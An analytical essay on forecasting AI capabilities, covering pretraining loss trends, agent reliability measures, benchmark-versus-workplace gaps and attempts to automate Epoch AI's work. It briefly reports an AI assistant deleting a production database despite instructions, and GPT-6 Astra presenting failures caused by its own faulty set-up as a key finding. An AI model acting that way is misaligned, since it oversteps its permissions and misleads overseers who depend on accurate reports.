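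*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record for METR. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token had been rising by about 2% per year and is now rising by about 17%. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the later decline in loss is four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend.

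### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

The ratio is so high largely because the first line is so flat. Better algorithms reduce loss in the same way as more computers do, so researchers combine the two as "effective" computing power. Under the scaling law, for loss to fall seven times as fast, the yearly growth factor of effective computing power must be raised to about the seventh power. If effective computing power had been growing fourfold per year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold per year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold per year, it would now have to grow about 17-fold, which is fast but conceivable.

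OpenAI's pretraining does seem to have nearly stalled for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then started to improve quickly with GPT-5.3. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks most of this sudden change can be explained from public information. OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Around March 2026 it finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company had far more computers than its previous runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

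Anthropic's record supports this explanation. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different texts, so nobody can compare their figures directly, but Anthropic had less catching up to do because its progress had not stalled. The sevenfold ratio is therefore probably a poor guide to how fast the field will move in 2027.

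The measurements may exaggerate the break. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The new tokens are longer on average, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If it doesn't, the chart leaves out some early progress, and its first line is too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the chart's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

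Even with these doubts, the evidence is against the claim that pretraining had reached its limit. Many people inferred a limit from the years when the loss stayed flat, but OpenAI's later models have gone well below that level. Raschka, who argued in 2025 that pretraining was merely "boring", would still like to see the loss plotted against computing power instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

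### Why lower loss doesn't mean a proportional gain in ability

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, the 22-point gap should make o3's horizon about 21 times as long as GPT-4o's. METR measured a similar ratio on the tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, where GPT-4o's horizon was 5 minutes and o3's was 119 minutes, or 24 times as long.

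In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about the company's models. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning at Anthropic brought large gains in the ECI with almost no change in loss.

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, yet METR found no corresponding change in the trend of the ECI or of its own capabilities index. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll. Models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work on a problem, and this skill can improve while loss stays the same. The researchers hypothesise that OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from that skill in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026,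 so that overall ability rose steadily throughout. This fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, but they would need loss records from more companies to test it.

Another reason is that loss counts every token equally, while success at a task may depend on a few of them. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a program are decisions that determine whether it works. If a model's chance of making each decision correctly rises from 25% to 50%, the average loss falls by only 0.007. But the chance of success at a task with five such decisions rises 32-fold, from 0.1% to 3.1%. If the model instead improves from 90% to 95% on the routine tokens, the loss falls by 0.054, nearly eight times as much, but the chance of getting the five decisions right does not change.

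A sevenfold faster fall in loss could therefore bring a large or small gain in ability, depending on which tokens the model has learned to predict. Researchers can forecast a training run's loss with a formula, but they have no comparable formula for the finished model's abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

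## Reliability and whether it can be reached within ten years

METR's figure of about 40 hours for the best models is for tasks that they complete half the time. That success rate is good enough for a programmer who can test the result and discard it if it fails, but not for a company that wants a model to run its payroll unsupervised. People who are hopeful about LLMs assume that ten more years of progress will make them reliable enough for such work.

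An average success rate measures only part of reliability. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of refund requests correctly. One always fails when the customer paid in a foreign currency, while the other fails on a random tenth of requests. A manager can send the foreign-currency requests to a person and trust the first agent with the rest, but someone has to check everything the second agent does.

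### Separate tests for the parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent gets the same result on repeated tries (consistency), copes with small changes to its instructions and tools (robustness), knows when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and avoids serious harm when it fails (safety). They took these categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

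Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 assignments for an assistant that can browse the web and handle files, and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where possible. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

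The score for consistency of results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Over two years, new models became only slightly more reliable overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a problem. Most models coped well with broken tools, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still made many of them fail. The newest models broke rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained common.

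The scoring explains part of this flat trend. If a model improves from never solving a task to solving it nine times in ten, its consistency score drops from 1 to 0.64, even though the model has become far more useful. The tests also stopped at models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, before GPT-6 Astra came out. The results are still good evidence that a higher success rate doesn't automatically improve the other properties.

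For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability, how well a system can return to a sound state after an error. Recoverability matters because most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. In a success rate, that failure has the same weight as a misspelt file name.

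### Invented facts

A model gives no warning when it invents a fact. Rabanser and colleagues report that in an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people around the world, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including invented facts and the work of checking for them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explains how training encourages models to make up facts. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that appeared only once in its training data. It could answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so developers who train for high scores get models that guess.

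The remedy they propose is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a test deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error, a model that is right with probability c can expect

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if c is greater than t. At t = 0.9 an error costs 9 points, so a model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% sure.

Language models are usually ranked by how many questions they answer correctly, which treats a wrong answer the same as declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5, released the same year, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. o4-mini ranks higher by correct answers, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

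A model can decline at the right moments only if its confidence is lower on the answers it is likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matches their success rate more closely than older models' did. However, a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which fifth of the results to check. Models' confidence became better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models.

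### The march of nines

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that progress in reliability is a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. He thinks each further nine takes about the same work, although it prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. He said his team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines of self-driving in about five years.

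At that pace, ten years would bring four to six nines of reliability. But Karpathy was giving an impression rather than a measurement, and Tesla's engineers were working on a single task.

The level of reliability that users need varies widely. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000, and an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Many office jobs would need only two or three nines (99% or 99.9% reliability), because human employees make mistakes too.

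### Two models of failure

To estimate when agents might reach 99%, one needs a formula that connects success with the length of a task. Toby Ord proposed the simplest one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task consists of many steps, and any of them can end the attempt. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour of human working time, then success on a task of length t is

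p(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. T then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon at one sixty-ninth of it.

METR's logistic curve, in the same notation, is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b), where b is the steepness. When b is low, the success rate changes slowly as tasks get longer or shorter. The table compares the two formulas. METR first published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and corrected an error in its calculations on 3 March.

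| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (METR) | 80% at constant failure rate | 99% at constant failure rate | 99% on logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 4.7 hours | 13 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Claude Mythos | about 17 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.5 hours | 15 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

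METR read its 80% figures off the logistic curve, so they can't confirm that curve. They are evidence against a single constant failure rate, however. Agents with such a rate would produce data in which b is at least 1, but METR's figures imply a b of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 after the correction and 0.8 for Mythos.

A low b has two possible explanations. One is that agents fail less often per hour as a task goes on, because an agent that gets through the first hours without failing has probably understood the job. Ord came to accept this view in 2026 and wrote that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The other is that tasks of the same length may differ greatly in difficulty.

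Ruiqi Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, yet its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes. The ratio between them is nearly 7, similar to the ratio METR found for GPT-5.

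If the failure rate were constant within each task, however much it differed between tasks, the task length at which four runs of the same task all succeed half the time would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. A reanalysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found it to be only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. On Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises with task length. Zhao's own experiments fit that result. Two openly available models made more mistakes in the first steps of an artificial task when the whole task had twice as many steps, largely because the instructions contained longer lists.

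This evidence favours the second explanation. METR's curve probably falls slowly because it combines tasks that an agent finds easy with others that it can't do at all, and agents probably don't become more reliable as they work through a task. But the experiments used one simple kind of task, and the results could be different for software projects.

### How long 99% would take

Suppose the goal is 99% success on tasks that take a person eight hours. With a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon would have to be 69 times as long as the task, or 552 hours. The logistic curve requires odds of 99 to 1, so

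T = 8 × 99^(1/b)

This is about 2,250 hours (more than a working year) with Mythos's b of 0.81, and about 48,000 hours (24 working years) with the b from the February figures for Opus 4.6. The next table starts from the present 40 hours and gives the time in months if the doubling time is METR's recent 3.6 months, its older seven months, or a slower fourteen months.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months | At 7 months | At 14 months |
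|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.8 | 14 | 27 | 53 |
| Logistic, Claude Mythos | 5.8 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| Logistic, Opus 4.6 corrected | 8.8 | 32 | 62 | 123 |
| Logistic, Opus 4.6 February | 10.2 | 37 | 72 | 143 |

Ten of the twelve estimates fall within ten years. The other two combine a sharp slowdown with the low b of Opus 4.6.

Both formulas also reproduce Karpathy's march of nines, because each further nine of reliability takes a fixed number of doublings, about 3.3 with a constant failure rate and 4.1 with Mythos's curve. If every doubling takes the same amount of time, so does every nine. At 3.6 months per doubling, a nine takes 12 to 15 months. At seven months per doubling, it takes about two years, which happens to be close to the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla.

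The calculation assumes that b stays the same as models improve. This has some support, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But b varies considerably between models. Replacing Opus 4.6's corrected b with Mythos's reduces the number of doublings needed by three, as much as an eightfold longer horizon would. Developers could therefore reach 99% sooner by removing careless errors on short tasks than by making models capable of longer ones.

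The starting point may be too favourable. According to Faisal, the 80% horizon for work that OpenAI's staff assign to models is about 16 minutes. Starting from 16 minutes would add nearly five doublings to the Mythos row, bringing the total time to 38 months at the fastest rate and just over twelve years at the slowest.

### Why 99% lies outside the data

Kwa and colleagues could not measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, and a 99% horizon would be much harder to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row, because an agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 5% chance of completing that many tasks without a failure. METR's January collection has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing one person on each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the human work behind METR's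 first paper.

The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them have a faulty answer key, an agent that does everything right will score 98%. Such faults are common. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Mythos's predicted 99% horizon of 3.6 minutes is also uncertain because it lies between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that the curve is flat. A tiny error in measuring success could move the horizon from one end of that range to the other. The months in the table therefore show how the answer depends on the assumptions, and they are not a forecast with a known margin of error.

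### Driverless cars

Driverless cars worked in demonstrations long before anyone could rely on them. Google began its project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. Karpathy told Patel that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought then that the technology was very close. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

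Waymo's driverless cars now appear to be safer on average than human drivers. In the company's own analyses, which cover many millions of miles, they had far fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas.

A low injury rate doesn't show that the cars can handle every unusual situation, since a car can misread a road closure without hitting anyone.

Waymo took about six years to get from Karpathy's perfect ride to a public service in one city, and another six to reach its present scale. That pace is compatible with AI agents becoming reliable in some jobs within ten years, but it doesn't support predicting reliability in all of them. Waymo achieved its record partly by limiting where the cars go, mapping those areas in detail and employing people who can advise a car remotely. A company could restrict an accounting agent in a similar way, but it could hardly do so with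 an agent meant to do any office job.

Software agents have some advantages over self-driving cars. They can practise millions of times in simulation without risk, and they can often undo a mistake or start again, whereas a car gets one attempt at each junction. But driving is one task with fairly clear rules, and a manoeuvre succeeds or fails within seconds, while a flaw in a contract drafted by an agent may cause no trouble for years.

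### Checking, retries and several agents

Developers don't have to wait for reliable models if they can build a reliable system from unreliable ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and a perfect checker rejects the failures. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Under the slower assumptions above, models would take years to become that reliable on a single attempt.

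However, repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, it would complete 50% of these tasks with one attempt and 62.5% with three, but never more than 67% however many times it retried. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports the same pattern more generally in METR's data, where all runs of the same task by the same agent had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

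The checker also has to be good. If it accepts every correct result and catches 90% of the wrong ones, then 97.6% of the results it accepts from an agent that is right 80% of the time will be correct. To reach 99%, it has to catch 96% of the errors. Automated tests may achieve this for a program with a precise specification, but a second LLM may not, because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same errors.

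If the task has a single short answer, several agents can vote on it instead. If each agent is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and it takes thirteen agents to pass 99%. Voting helps less when the agents tend to make the same mistakes, and it can't correct a mistake they all make.

Another option is to divide a long task into parts and check each one before the next begins. This prevents early errors from spoiling later work, and it may help with the problem in Zhao's experiments, where longer tasks made even the first steps harder. But to have a 99% chance of getting a task with eight parts entirely right, an agent and its checker must get each part right 99.87% of the time. The parts also have to fit together, which checking each part on its own cannot establish.

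Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants have become popular despite their errors because people review their work. Suppose an agent does an eight-hour job correctly 80% of the time, and a person needs one hour to check the result and eight to redo it if it is wrong. The person spends an average of 2.6 hours per job instead of eight. If checking takes as long as doing the work, as it can with a legal opinion or a research plan, the average rises to 9.6 hours, and the person would be better off without the agent.

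## Why agents do better on tests than in daily work

In METR's tests, the best models complete half of the tasks that take a person about 40 hours. Researchers at OpenAI already hand much of their work to agents and check the results, but in October 2026, agents working there without help completed slightly less than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

### Work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

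The OpenAI figure comes from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's study of its own use of agents, published on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These tasks were jobs that researchers had given to agents, not tasks designed as a test, so OpenAI had to work out afterwards how hard each one was and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, described the approach in September. OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would have needed, used an AI classifier to judge success, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome.

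Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes can put the measured success rate well above or below the true one. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks had an uncertain outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70. Their true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Agents' success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (inference). Dividing work into verifiable tasks and judgment tasks doesn't easily explain this gap, because engineers can usually test inference code. Some coding jobs inside a large company are evidently much harder for agents than the coding tasks in benchmarks.

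Researchers changed what they delegated while the models improved, and either or both could explain the rise since March. If agents complete 60% of well-specified tasks and 10% of the others, increasing the well-specified share from 26% to 72% would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the models. But people who trust their agents more may also give them harder jobs, which would hide some of the models' progress. OpenAI's September report did find that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

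METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the task the same. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This supports the view that better models caused part of OpenAI's rise. However, the study was a pilot, and its task had a clear measure of success in the script's running time, so it doesn't show how much better models help with vaguer work.

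OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents often need that direction. Without help, they still failed 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. In data from earlier in the year, more than half of the successes at that length had needed at least one human intervention.

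An agent that fails this often can still be very useful. The median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

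### How Naam compares tests with daily work

The technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam finds that at 80% success, Google's benchmark scores imply horizons 41 times as long as those in daily work, a larger gap than the 33-fold one at OpenAI. The Google data come from the documentation for its model Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also found that the original version of AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, overshot both companies' figures by more than 110 times.

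Naam estimates a model's time horizon from benchmarks by converting its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours. One can do this by starting with a model whose horizon METR has measured and doubling that horizon for every 5 points the other model scores above it.

GPT-5 scores 150 and has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes on METR's January tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166. The 16-point difference equals 3.2 doublings, so Astra's 50% horizon should be about 33 hours. Its 80% horizon should be about 6 hours if its success rate falls with task length as Claude Mythos's does. Naam's ratio of 33 implies about 9 hours, so his conversion gives somewhat longer horizons.

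The internal horizon comes from success rates on real work. OpenAI has published two such rates, which are enough for a rough check. The table is based on METR's success curve, fitted to those two rates with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
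| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October result matches the 16 minutes that Faisal reports. The gap depends on the required success rate. METR's 40 hours is about 18 times OpenAI's 50% horizon, while Naam finds a ratio of 33 at an 80% success rate.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends imply. The table shows the same pattern, but its 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, since they are extrapolated to tasks of about 15 minutes from success rates on tasks of at least two hours. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 11% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would appear to have fallen from 22 minutes to 16. The 50%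 horizon is closer to the task lengths that were measured. It grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced 3.9-fold growth. Agents therefore improved quickly at daily work, though probably not as quickly as on tests.

One of Naam's comparisons overstates the difference. He reconstructs the best models' horizon on 1 September as 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. But on Mythos's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. The ratio of 33 fits METR's own measurements much better.

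### Three objections

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI may be a poor guide to a model's time horizon. The index does mix different skills, and Lee reports that Astra scores 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering. Using 164 instead of the overall score of 166 would reduce the ratio from 33 to 25. Starting from METR's 40 hours instead of the index gives about 26. Naam's figure is therefore imprecise, but most of the gap remains.

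Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google would underestimate the best agents. But its lead on tests is small. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering, 3 points above Astra, which means a horizon about 1.5 times as long. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's later speed-up let it catch up with OpenAI, which also suggests a modest lead. And a better model from another company wouldn't explain the difference Naam describes, which is between the benchmark results of OpenAI's models and the same models' daily work.

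The gap could still be smaller at Anthropic. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's rate of success without help. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's assessment because of Anthropic's redactions.

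The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to make a bad idea work. Few of METR's tasks are impossible, because a person has already completed most of them. Impossible tasks matter especially when the threshold is 80% success. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The next table shows how OpenAI's October figures would change without the impossible tasks.

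| Share of impossible tasks (assumed) | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest | Naam's ratio becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 33 |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes | 16 |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours | 7 |

Even if nearly a third of the tasks were impossible, the gap would still be sevenfold. Employees also get impossible requests, and good ones soon report that the job can't be done. A fair grader should count it as a success when an agent does the same, and as a failure when it works for hours and then delivers something useless.

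### METR's judgment tasks

Models designed evaluations for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, although METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar". Both can be true, because a design can barely meet a minimum standard and still not be one a researcher would choose to use.

The newer models' rating is a real improvement on the previous year's, but nobody can convert that improvement into a doubling time, because the difference between the two ratings has no unit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

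Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 before release on a similar dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. This kind of task is easy to repeat, but it only measures whether a model agrees with the raters, who may disagree among themselves. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) added a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

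In June, the difference between well-defined and open-ended work showed up in a single model. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the reliability tests in the previous section, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

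### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has tried giving its own work to AI, an idea that came from one of its researchers, Anson Ho. In a post for Epoch AI, he proposed that people regularly test how well AI does tasks from their jobs. The models failed every task he chose, though he expected that to change before the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger collection of tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. An agent has to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Graders check its work against a list of requirements they would also apply to an employee's. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model.

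In October, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In November, Hong tested six models, and none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two have nearly the same ECI score. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they do a job.

A model that scores 82% may finish far fewer than 82% of its tasks. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 82%, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a probability of 93% for each. The last requirements may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

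In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who knew the experiment's purpose would probably have suspected the set-up. Models showed similar weaknesses in research in the November test. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check themselves wouldn't have solved the problem.

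These scores are biased against the models. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work.

### Four explanations for the gap

Four factors probably contribute to the gap between tests and daily work: requests at work are often unclear, agents lack background that employees have, much of the work gives no quick sign of success, and test designers choose tasks they can grade. These factors lead to different expectations for the next few years.

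Unclear requests should be the easiest problem to reduce. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and Karpathy complained that agents don't ask when they are confused. If unclear requests are the main cause of the gap, results will improve as people learn to write better requests and developers train agents to ask questions. Success rates would then rise even between model releases. A company could check whether the request was the problem by having someone who knows the job rewrite a failed one and give it to the same model again.

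Missing context may explain much more of Naam's ratio. METR bases its task lengths on the times of newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same jobs. At that rate, a job that takes an OpenAI employee 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. If OpenAI's estimates are for employees who know the code, measuring both horizons in newcomers' time reduces the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take", so the size of this correction is uncertain.

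If lack of context is the main cause, companies that write down their decisions and let agents read them should get better results from agents than companies that don't. The gap between tests and daily work would persist where important knowledge exists only in employees' heads, until agents can learn on the job. Continual learning that works could close much of that gap quickly.

Agents also do badly at freelance work, and missing company knowledge can't explain this, because freelancers are outsiders too. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. Many of the projects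 involve images, sound or 3D models, which may account for some of the failures, but clients' standards are also hard to turn into an automatic reward for training.

This lack of quick feedback is the most worrying explanation for anyone hoping for ten years of steady gains. If judgment tasks improve only as a side effect of training on verifiable ones, the gap will widen. Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. Owen (2026) answers "No" to the question in the paper's title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

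ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, explores what slower progress in judgment would mean for forecasts. In his model of AI research, one skill is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, which a lab can check by running the large experiment. Another is judging whether the measured gain has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI surpasses the top experts in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. The half is an assumption, and METR's improved verdict on evaluation design suggests that judgment doesn't stand still. Even so, this pessimistic assumption delays his forecast by 20 months, not by decades.

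The choice of tests would create a gap even if models improved equally fast at everything, because, as Naam points out, automatic grading favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. If the messy tasks are simply harder, agents will do as well in daily work as they now do on benchmarks, but after a delay. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's recent pace. Around the middle of 2028, agents would then reach in daily work the horizon that today's benchmarks imply. At the five-month doubling time of OpenAI's 50% horizon, the delay would be about two years. If the 80% horizon really doubles only every 19 months, the delay would be about eight years.

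## Superhuman expertise in academic fields

The hopeful forecast includes systems that outdo any professor in the professor's own subject. But a professor does several kinds of work, and by December 2026 models had surpassed people at some of them while remaining poor at others. It helps to separate four levels of expertise:

1. Answering expert questions, which specialists can settle with methods they already know.
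2. Solving a set problem that nobody has solved.
3. Choosing problems worth solving.
4. Building theories that reorganise a field, as natural selection did for biology.

"Superhuman" is also ambiguous, because it can mean better than the average expert, the best one or the whole field. A system that beats the average expert is a useful assistant. To beat the whole field, it has to do something that all the field's researchers together have not managed, and how impressive that is depends on how hard they have tried.

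### Expert calculations in physics

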